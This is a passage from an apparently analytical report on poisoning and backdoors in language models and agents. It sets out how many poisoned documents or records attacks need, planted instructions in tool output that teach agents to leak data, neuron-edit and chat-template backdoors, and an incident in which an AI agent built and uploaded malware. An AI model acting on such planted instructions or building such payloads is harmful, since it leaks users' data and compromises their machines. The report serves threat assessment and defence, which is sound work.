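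In this experiment, a share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. With 50,000 documents it appeared on 0.8 per cent, which shows how noisy these single runs were. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study. The two studies differ in payload, trigger and later training, so it isn't clear which difference made the backdoor so much weaker.

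Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size, just as Zhang and colleagues kept their corpus constant. Their results therefore cannot show whether a command-running backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents. An assessor can reasonably use 250 documents as a planning figure for a crude payload planted in pretraining. If the payload has to survive the training that turns the model into an agent, a few thousand documents may be enough for occasional success, but nobody has established how many are needed for reliable success.

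### From a web page to the corpus

An attacker on the open web also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web page would get that far. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. On copies of the pages that had comments, they replaced the comments with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the copies through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

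*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The largest loss comes from pages without comments. An attacker who looked only for pages with comments would avoid that loss and need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 successful posts.

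Both numbers are probably too low for the attack in the 250-document study. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents more than thirty times as long. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

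The researchers posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments, and a company's private filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Their method can also rule out an attack. For example, text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data, because the crawler saves the page without the ad content.

### Contributors and labellers

A person who contributes to a curated source has a shorter route, because developers seek out such sources and filter them less suspiciously. Wikipedia is the obvious case. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of its tokens, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of an earlier version of Dolma. That would be enough even for an attack that needed a 0.1 per cent share. (An attacker can also change web pages after a dataset has indexed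 them, which is a weakness in provenance records.)

Someone who can only assign labels cannot paste a yellow square onto a road sign, but can mislabel the signs that already have a sticker. A contractor who labels 2 per cent of 50,000 pictures has 1,000 pictures to work with. We cannot judge whether that is enough from the 250-document result, which concerns language models and does not carry over to image classifiers. An owner can limit the risk by having two people label the same pictures independently, so that one dishonest labeller cannot decide a label alone.

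### Fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a single supplier can easily provide a large share of one. Souly and colleagues tested the fixed-number rule here too. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They note, however, that researchers have studied the practical side of this attack less, such as whether a contractor could get poisoned examples accepted.

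*Malice in Agentland* (October 2025) gives the most detailed figures for agents. Its threat models include the data supplier and the attacker who alters the environment, both described earlier, as well as someone who publishes a base model that already has a backdoor. In the main experiments, the payload was a tool call that sent the user's private information to the attacker's server. The researchers used two standard tests for agents, τ-Bench, where the agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

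In the shop test, the dishonest supplier poisoned a set of about 4,000 training records. With 40 poisoned records the backdoor never worked. With 80 it worked on about 1 per cent of tasks, and with 100 (2.5 per cent of the set) it worked on 97 per cent. On web tasks, the backdoor worked 99.1 per cent of the time with 454 poisoned records (1 per cent of the set), and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The backdoored agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents trained on clean records.

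These results don't establish whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of records, because the researchers did not vary the amount of clean data while holding the poison constant. They do show that the number depends on what the model has to learn. On the web, with 5 per cent of the records poisoned, a natural-looking trigger worked 98.2 per cent of the time and a random string of the same length 8.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between a folder path and rare characters. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody could type by accident may therefore have to plant more data.

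### The $100 experiment

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that a researcher had planted a security flaw in an open-weight model's coding for under $100. The Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) links to the original source, a post on X by Katie Paxton-Fear. She lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

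Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests and on subjects the examples had not covered. The work took about an hour.

Antipov gives no attack success rate and describes no trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everyone, it did not have a backdoor in the strict sense, and an ordinary code review would have a fair chance of exposing the flaws. Paxton-Fear also ran the training herself, so her ten examples did not have to get past a reviewer or compete with a developer's own data, as a contractor's would. The $100 therefore covers producing a bad model but not getting anyone to use it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich,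 Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison for attacks on data. It describes how poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, can turn coding agents against their users.

Paxton-Fear also reported that larger models were easier to alter than small ones. Other results are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor became more reliable as the models grew. In the shop test, poisoning 5 per cent of the records gave a success rate of 47 per cent in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 per cent in models with 7 to 32 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to favour one brand over another, a form of poisoning without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and their largest less than 15 per cent. The evidence doesn't justify relying on a larger model to resist poisoning, or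 raising the risk estimate simply because a model is large.

### The environment an agent learns from

Developers often train a small agent on records of a stronger agent's work. An attacker who can write to a page or tool that the stronger agent uses can hide an instruction there to leak data. If the stronger agent follows it, the leak appears in the record as part of the job, and the small agent learns to leak data too.

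In *Malice in Agentland* the researchers put such instructions into a tool's output and into web pages. This produced 200 poisoned records in the shop test (5 per cent of the set) and 1,242 in the web test (2.3 per cent). The web records got past two models that the collection process used to relabel them and judge their quality. Agents trained on the poisoned sets leaked data on 100 per cent of shop tasks and about 92 per cent of web tasks when they met the same instruction.

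The trigger here is the instruction itself, so this attack looks a lot like prompt injection and may not deserve the name "backdoor". To check, the researchers gave the small agents the instruction before training, and they obeyed it 17 per cent of the time in the shop test and 41 per cent on the web. Training therefore made an existing weakness much worse. The attacker has to get the instruction in front of the agent twice, once while the developer collects the records and again after deployment. Someone who owns a website that the agent visits regularly could do both.

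### Why screening has to catch most of the poison

The same researchers tried to catch the poisoned records with four guardrail models, which are built to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8 per cent of those from the dishonest supplier. The most sensitive model also flagged about half of the clean shop records, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service involves.

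Records from the poisoned environment contained an explicit malicious instruction, so they should have been easier to find. One guardrail caught 69 per cent of them in the web test with no false alarms, but the best detection rate in the shop test was 21 per cent.

How much these detection rates help depends on the number of records the attack needs. If the attacker places *n* poisoned records and screening removes a fraction *d*, the attack still works as long as

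*n*(1 − *d*) ≥ *k*.

Removing 21 per cent of the 200 records in the shop test would leave 158, well above the 100 that gave near-total success. Screening would have to remove at least 60 per cent to bring the number down to 80, where the backdoor hardly worked. On the web, the best guardrail would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 records. The researchers count this as a success for the attacker because 225 records had some effect. But 370 is between 225, which barely worked, and 454, which worked almost every time, so the outcome is less certain than they suggest. Both thresholds also come from the experiments with the dishonest supplier, and the environment attack may need a different number.

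Because the rise between 80 and 100 records is so steep, a modest improvement in screening can either stop the attack or have no effect. An owner who doesn't know *k* cannot tell which will happen. Limiting how many records any one supplier or website can contribute is often the better control, since it works even when every poisoned record looks harmless.

### Whether clean fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor

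A developer who downloads a poisoned base model may not be able to fix it by training it on clean data. In *Malice in Agentland*, airline agents still leaked data on more than 90 per cent of tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. For web agents the rate stayed at 100 per cent, even though the developer retrained them on a clean version of the same dataset that the attacker had poisoned.

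These backdoors were unusually strong, however. The attacker had poisoned half of the training data for the airline model and a quarter for the web model, far more than the earlier experiments needed. A backdoor planted with a few hundred records might fade sooner. In a further test that partly answers this objection, the researchers took a shop agent trained with only 5 per cent poison and rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The reward gave the agent no reason to stop leaking data, because it could leak a customer's address and still complete the order.

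### How much access attackers have in practice

All of these experiments assume that the attacker already has some access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examined how realistic such assumptions are by comparing the threat models behind six widely studied kinds of attack with the answers of 271 practitioners who use AI in industry. Every threat model applied to some real systems, but research often assumed access that attackers rarely have in practice.

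The small-count results do not refute this. They show that an attacker needs to place only a small amount of data, but the attacker still needs a way to place it. If a company fine-tunes a model only on records that its own staff wrote and reviewed, an outsider cannot add even the 100 poisoned records that would be enough. The results do undermine a common reason for dismissing the threat, which is that an outsider controls too small a share of the data to matter. The survey also predates the 250-document study and the agent experiments, so its respondents described systems that were less likely to learn from records of agents browsing the web.

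Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

An assessor can combine the survey with the experiments by asking, for each position, whether an outsider holds it and, if so, whether that outsider could place enough data. The company with staff-written records can rule out an outside supplier of fine-tuning examples, but it still has to consider a dishonest employee. If its base model learned from web text, it cannot rule out an attacker who publishes on the open web. It has to rely on the base model's developer to filter out that attacker's data, and it probably cannot inspect the filters.

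## Attackers who can reach the model, its code or its file

An organisation can check every training record and still deploy a backdoored model, because attackers can alter the model after training or tamper with the software that builds it, which comes from many suppliers. These attackers need write access to the model or to something that processes it, or a victim who will download their version. They don't have to get poisoned data past a developer's filters.

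### Retrained weights

The most familiar way to put a backdoor into a model's weights is through training. An attacker downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on poisoned examples and uploads the result under a similar name. Reese and colleagues considered this threat in TrojAI and cited PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered a model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it under a lookalike name to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. The altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

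*Kerkoporta* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Its payloads are tool calls, the structured commands that an agent's software extracts from the model's output and executes. A malicious tool call does damage even when the agent's written reply to the user looks normal.

On 12 November 2026, Minnich and colleagues, from Microsoft's Defender research group and AI Red Team, published the study of coding agents mentioned earlier. The agent can end up running an attacker's code whether the developer trains on a poisoned dataset or downloads a poisoned checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The important difference for a threat model is that the developer can at least search a dataset for odd examples before using it, while a checkpoint comes without the examples used to train it.

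### A few edited neurons

An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the weights, without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a separate Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing fewer than ten neurons. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the idea behind their method, Lazarus, in February 2026.

The method relies on how a language model's feed-forward layers work. Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons and adds up their contributions:

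output(*h*) = Σ *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(*h*) *w*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(*h*) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to it, and *w*<sub>*n*</sub> is what that neuron adds to the output. Some neurons are dormant, meaning *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(*h*) stays close to zero on normal text, so changing their *w*<sub>*n*</sub> has almost no effect until something makes them respond. Zeng and colleagues altered dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer so that, when the trigger is present, each responds and pushes the model to write one token of a command.

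The attack changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters built for command-line work, using 23 example runs to set the new values. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones. A model with 27 billion parameters was harder to control: editing six neurons gave an attack success rate of 51 per cent with 23 examples and 83.7 per cent with about 2,400. The edited version of this larger model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work, so a buyer who compared benchmark scores would see little sign of the edit.

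An edit of seven neurons can make the model output only a very short command, but that command can fetch a longer script, as in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment. The agent's permissions, not the size of the edit, therefore limit the harm.

The attacker needs write access to the weights, but no control over the victim's prompts or agent software. It helps to know which agent software the victim uses, because each program accepts commands in its own format. When Zeng and colleagues tested one edit in a format they had not prepared it for, the model produced exactly the right command 40 per cent of the time. An insider who can look up the format therefore has an advantage over someone who publishes a model for strangers and has to guess it.

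Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for the edit. The detector flagged 91.4 per cent of edited test models without needing a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7 per cent of unedited ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, is quoted in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) as saying that comparison with the original weights is more reliable. Legitimate fine-tuning changes most weights a little, whereas this edit changes a few of them a lot. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after each update. The company has not seen attackers use the technique.

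This comparison works less well against a backdoor trained into the model, since malicious fine-tuning also changes weights broadly. Having the original still helps. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect in models fine-tuned from a known source, because a detector could focus on what had changed. However, theorists have proved that some backdoors in weights cannot be detected even with full access to the model.

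### The network's architecture

A network's architecture is its layers and the connections between them. An attacker who can change the architecture can add a path that does nothing on normal input but overrides the network's output when the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these attacks.

Architectural backdoors are treated separately mainly because retraining doesn't remove them. In an experiment described in the survey, Langford and colleagues reset all of a backdoored image classifier's weights and trained it again on clean pictures. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, while a backdoor of the stop-sign kind, which exists only in the weights, worked less than 2 per cent of the time. An owner who retrains from scratch to remove a suspected backdoor therefore has to replace the network's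 definition as well.

Some architectural backdoors also let one user attack another. Services often process requests from several users in one batch to save time. In an attack by Küchler and colleagues, altered connections let one user read or change the answers going to others in the same batch. A test that submits one input at a time could not reveal this, because the attack needs requests from at least two users.

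Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of TrojAI because they thought a buyer could easily notice an altered architecture. They argue that most models use a published design, so a buyer can check the network's definition on receipt and ask the seller to justify any deviation. Childress and colleagues are more worried, and they cite a user study in which only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added section.

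The disagreement is mostly about whether the buyer has a reference design to compare the network with. Software can compare a standard network with its published design and find an extra branch. A reviewer of an unfamiliar design has no such reference. Neither does the buyer of a network designed by automated search, which may contain many odd-looking connections for innocent reasons. Reese and colleagues' argument is sound for standard models. To check a bespoke model, the buyer needs a specification from its designer and should obtain it separately from the model.

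### Training code, compilers and software packages

Anyone who can edit a training script can make it add poisoned examples as it loads the data. The stored dataset stays clean, so an audit of it would not find them. The developer needs to review changes to the script and keep a record of which version produced the model.

An attacker can also add a backdoor later, through the compiler, which turns the network's definition into instructions for a particular chip. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack of this kind whose trigger is a very specific pattern in the input data. The source code and the trained weights are both clean, and accuracy on normal input doesn't change. Finding the backdoor requires taking apart the compiled program. Export tools, which save a network in a format that other software can read, offer attackers the same opportunity. The survey cites forensic scans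 of networks that acquired extra dormant sections only when a tampered tool saved them.

Inspecting the model before compilation misses both attacks. A developer can compile the same source with a second, independently obtained tool and compare how the two results behave, but this may miss a rare trigger. Controlling where the build tools come from is the stronger measure.

Build tools and agent software also depend on packages that other people maintain. In 2022, attackers used a fake package called torchtriton to collect data from the computers of people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) includes this attack among its case studies. More recently, two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub Actions, a service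 that builds and publishes software automatically, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026).

Neither attack planted a backdoor in a model, but a thief with credentials for a build service may be able to replace the weights or training code that the service handles. A threat model should therefore include a compromised package as a possible route to implantation access, even when the malicious code has nothing to do with AI.

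### Compressed and converted copies

Developers usually publish weights at full numerical precision, which makes the files large. Volunteers then produce quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Most of these copies use the GGUF format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026.

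The person who makes the quantised copy can retrain or edit the weights first, so a stranger gets the same access as a hired trainer. The easiest check, comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the original's, no longer works because quantisation changes the hash even if the volunteer was honest. Zeng and colleagues' comparison is still useful, since quantisation changes weights broadly and an edit to a few neurons should stand out. An owner with enough computing power can avoid relying on a volunteer's copy by downloading the developer's release and quantising it in-house.

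Security teams should test the copy of the model they will deploy. Testing the full-precision model does not cover a compressed version made by someone else.

### The chat template

The email assistant described earlier had a backdoor in its chat template, while its weights were clean. The altered template produces exactly the same text as the original until the trigger phrase appears in the user's latest message. It then adds a hidden instruction above the operator's own, where models give instructions the most authority.

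The researchers tested this on eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent. In another test, the models included a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The attack also took control of agents' tools in two standard benchmarks and bypassed every prompt-injection defence the benchmarks offered. Those defences check what users and tools send to the model for malicious text, but in this attack the template supplies the instruction.

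Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered files too. A person reading the template could find the change, though it adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may have hundreds. Comparing the template with the original developer's is quicker and more reliable. Large-scale review also looks feasible, because all those GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A hosting site could have people read every one, and then only new ones.

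### Malicious templates in public repositories

Hidden triggers in templates have appeared in real attacks since January 2026, when Reese and colleagues wrote that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in such attacks. On 26 November 2026 the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the result, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the model.

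Three of the models, with 482 downloads, came from an account called timdedid. Their templates checked for a trigger phrase, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) identifies as "What is". When a user typed the phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The attack did not require changing the weights, and Malspark's repair tool leaves them unchanged when it rebuilds a clean file.

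The trigger "What is" is so common that ordinary users will supply it, so the attacker needs no activation access. Such a common trigger also makes the backdoor easy to find, because a tester who connected the agent to an isolated machine and asked a few questions would probably see it try to download something. The attackers seem to have cared more about infecting many machines quickly than about keeping the backdoor hidden for long.

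The other two models came from an account called Mir2k and had 1,946 downloads. Each file contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, hidden after the weights where model-loading software never reads. On 26 November the account changed both templates so that the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user copied and ran it. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the hidden program but not the template that produced the command, so checking the repository only on the day of download would not have revealed the whole attack.

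All five were advertised as "uncensored", a label for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Someone who chooses such a model expects its weights to differ from the official release, so they may dismiss a mismatch in the weights, but they have less reason to dismiss an unexplained change to the template.

Five models in more than three million repositories is a rate of about one in 650,000. All five were GGUF models, and measured against April's count of about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, the rate would be roughly one in 36,000. Düzgün notes that models in other common formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file, which an attacker could also alter. Only hiding a program after the weights is specific to GGUF. Other scans give much larger totals because they look for other things. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code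 in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models. Protect AI's scanner flagged 51,700 models for all kinds of unsafe or suspicious content, including some with sections that resembled architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown that those sections can be triggered. Malspark's tool looks for malicious templates and hidden bytes, so its low count doesn't show how common backdoors in weights are.

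### Where a backdoor ends and malware begins

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another attack, which JFrog reported in November 2026. On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small version of the Llama language model. Its files included a program for stealing passwords and access keys, which ran when someone loaded the model and allowed its bundled code to run. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the fake. The agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

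This was ordinary malware, because a file with no weights cannot contain a model that behaves well until it meets a trigger. The timdedid models were backdoors by the definition used here, even though their payload was a command to fetch an ordinary script. The Mir2k models are harder to classify. Their hidden program is malware, and their altered template changes all of the model's answers. Because the change needs no trigger, they fall outside the strict definition.

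The same type of artefact can carry different kinds of attack. JFrog's first fake also had a malicious chat template, which tried to break out of the template software and run code on the host computer. A sandbox that confines the template to harmless operations would stop that attack, but not the timdedid template, which used only permitted operations to add text to a prompt.

The most useful distinction for a risk assessment is whether the harm depends on the model's output. JFrog's program could steal keys as soon as someone loaded the file, so the owner needs a safe file format, a loader that refuses bundled code and an isolated machine. The timdedid attack worked only if an agent acted on the model's output, so restricting the agent's commands would also have stopped it. The Mir2k attack needed both a hidden program and a person willing to run the model's suggestion.

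### Insiders

An insider may already have the write access that an outsider has to obtain. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intern at ByteDance. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, the intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Few details are public, and none involve a trigger, so this was sabotage rather than a backdoor, but it suggests that a junior employee could change a training run at a large company.

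The other insider cases, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern people accused of stealing code or trade secrets. They are weaker evidence about backdoors, because planting one requires permission to change a file, not just to read it. An assessor should ask separately who can read the weights and who can replace the copy that goes into service, since many engineers may need the first permission but few need the second.

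The Lazarus edit makes write access more dangerous. To train in a backdoor, an insider would have to run a job that colleagues might notice, whereas the edit changes only a few neurons and takes little computing. Requiring a second person to approve each new set of weights helps only if that person compares the weights with the training run's recorded output. A reviewer who checked only benchmark scores would probably approve the edited model.

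Reese and colleagues also point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which regularly discards its computing environments and starts fresh ones. This removes changes an insider makes inside a running environment, but not changes to the stored copy from which each new environment starts.

### Hosting providers

When a company rents its AI infrastructure, the provider and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems may be able to alter the company's models. Reese and colleagues describe two investigations by the security firm Wiz. On SAP's AI platform, poor security settings let Wiz's researchers move through the shared infrastructure and reach customers' private AI artefacts. On Hugging Face, weak separation between customers let them reach both public and private models. Reese and colleagues say that such flaws would let an attacker start modifying models. Wiz reported the SAP flaws so that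 the company could fix them.

Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Customers can check this only for models of which they have an independent copy.

Moving a model to the company's own servers removes the risk from other tenants but not from insiders, and the company then has to defend those servers itself. A customer who reaches a model only through a hosted service can't inspect its weights or template, and so has to rely on the provider's evidence and on limits to what the model's answers can affect.

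### Which check fits which artefact

| Artefact | Access needed | Plausible attacker | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Permission to publish a model that the victim downloads, or to replace the victim's copy | Uploader with a lookalike name, training contractor, insider | Obtain the developer's own release; examine what changed from the declared base model |
| Weights with a few edited neurons | Write access to the weights | Insider, intruder at a host, person who redistributes models | Compare with the original for large changes to a few neurons |
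| Architecture | Ability to change the network's definition | Model supplier, design contractor | Match it against the published design or a separately obtained specification |
| Training code | Permission to change the script or a package it uses | Employee, maintainer of a package, thief with build credentials | Review every change; record which version produced the model |
| Compiler or export tool | Control of the tool or of where the victim gets it | Tool supplier, intruder in the build system | Control the source of build tools; compare results from an independent tool |
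| Quantised or converted copy | Permission to publish the copy | Volunteer converter, malicious uploader | Convert the official release in-house, or compare the copy's weights with it |
| Chat template | Permission to publish or edit the model's file | Uploader, intruder using a publisher's account | Compare with the developer's template at download and after each update |
| Code or hidden programs in a model file | Permission to publish the file | Ordinary cybercriminal | Scan the whole file; refuse bundled code; load it on an isolated machine |
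| Model on a hosted service | Write access inside the provider | Provider's employee, intruder, another customer if separation fails | Ask for evidence of who can change the model; limit what its answers can trigger |

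## What provenance records do and do not establish

Most of the checks on model files compare a suspect copy with a trusted one, such as the developer's own chat template or the official weights. That moves the question back a step, to why anyone should trust the official release. Provenance records are the usual answer, but they can support four different claims:

- Integrity: the file has not changed since its publication.
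- Origin: the file came from the party named as its publisher.
- Lineage: the owner knows what went into the file and what each party did with it.
- Trustworthy inputs: nobody had tampered with the data, base model or code that went into it.

Claims about a model's integrity, origin and lineage can all be true even if the model is poisoned. Most available tools address these claims, because a computer can check whether two files match but not whether the person who wrote a web page was honest.

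### What each tool can prove

Let *H*(*m*) be the hash, or short fingerprint, of a file *m*. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A buyer who receives a file *m*′ and has the publisher's hash *h* checks that

*H*(*m*′) = *h*.

The buyer has to get the hash *h* from somewhere the attacker does not control. If it is on the same page as the download, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

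A digital signature removes much of that difficulty. The publisher signs *H*(*m*) with a private key and releases the signature with the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed that file, but they still need to know whose key it is. The timdedid account could have signed its malicious models, and each signature would have been valid for timdedid.

A model usually consists of several files, so model signing applies the signature to a list of their hashes. If the list covers the weights but leaves out a separate template file, someone can swap the template and the signature check will still pass.

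Build attestations and bills of materials both describe a model's lineage. A bill of materials is a list of components, which a supplier may have typed in by hand. A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that ran a training or conversion job. It links the hash of the output to the hashes of the inputs and the version of the script, so a supplier would have to tamper with the build system to leave something out.

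| Tool | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Integrity, if the buyer gets the hash separately | Who made the file, and from what |
| Signature, model signing | Integrity and origin | Everything that happened before signing |
| Build attestation | Lineage of one step | Whether the inputs were clean; whether an intruder controlled the build system |
| Bill of materials | Lineage, as the supplier declares it | Whether the list is complete and correct |
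| Dataset documentation | Lineage of the data, with some evidence of how far to trust them | Whether the data still match the description |

Dataset documentation comes closest to supporting the claim that the inputs are trustworthy, because it can describe who wrote the data and how the curators filtered it. This gives a buyer some reason for confidence, but it is not a test of the data.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

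Suppose an honest developer trains a language model on web text without noticing that it includes a few hundred poisoned documents, which may be enough for a crude payload. The developer signs the model and releases it with an accurate bill of materials that names the web crawl. A bank downloads the model and verifies the records. Every check passes because the file is intact, it came from the developer, and the list of inputs is correct, but the model still has a backdoor.

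If the bank has the right public key and the cryptography is sound, the signature shows only that nobody without the developer's private key changed the signed files after signing. This rules out a lookalike upload, an intruder at a hosting site who edits a few neurons, and a stranger who replaces a signed template. It does not rule out poisoned data, a tampered training script, an insider who alters the weights before signing, or someone who has stolen the key. It also does not show that the file is current, because a release that the developer has withdrawn still has a valid signature.

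In terms of probability, let *B* be the event that someone plants a backdoor before signing, and *A* the event that someone plants one afterwards. Then

*P*(backdoor) = *P*(*B*) + *P*(*A* and not *B*).

A valid signature brings the second term close to zero but does not change *P*(*B*). If the bank got the model from an unfamiliar mirror site, the second term may have been most of the risk. If it downloaded the model directly from the developer, that term was probably already small, so the signature changes little.

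The protection also ends once anyone modifies the model. If the bank's engineers quantise or fine-tune it, the new file needs its own signature, preferably with an attestation that ties it to the original.

Signatures and hashes become more useful once someone discovers the backdoor. Every intact copy of a release has the same hash, so the developer can identify the affected release exactly and each customer can check within minutes whether they have it.

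### Web data that change after the record is made

A record of training data can be accurate when it is made and still point to content that later changes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this for large datasets of captioned images in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the curators of these datasets publish only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the image at an address after the curator has indexed it.

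The simplest way to tamper with a web-scraped dataset is to buy a lapsed domain that hosts some of its images. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. The curators of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect it, so on the day it was released 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

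Because the attacker cannot change the captions, Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone was enough. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified the target image 60 per cent of the time. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, but an attacker could insert triggered images in the same way. The researchers also bought several expired domains from each dataset and monitored requests for the images, returning an error message each time. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

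One defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image with the dataset's list of URLs and have the download tool discard any image that does not match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites routinely resize and re-encode images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images.

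Their other attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. At the time of the study, these snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could therefore predict when the snapshot would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article shortly before. The snapshot kept the attacker's text even after volunteers removed it from the site. The earlier estimate of 6.5 per cent for Wikipedia is for this attack on the English edition. The figure was 25.3 per cent in the most exposed of the other languages that Carlini and colleagues studied.

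A hash does not defend against frontrunning, because it would only confirm that the developer had an exact copy of the poisoned snapshot. Holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors would help, raising the share of vandalism caught from about 50 to 90 per cent.

The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But three datasets released after the paper first came out had no hashes. Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

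### Data that another model wrote

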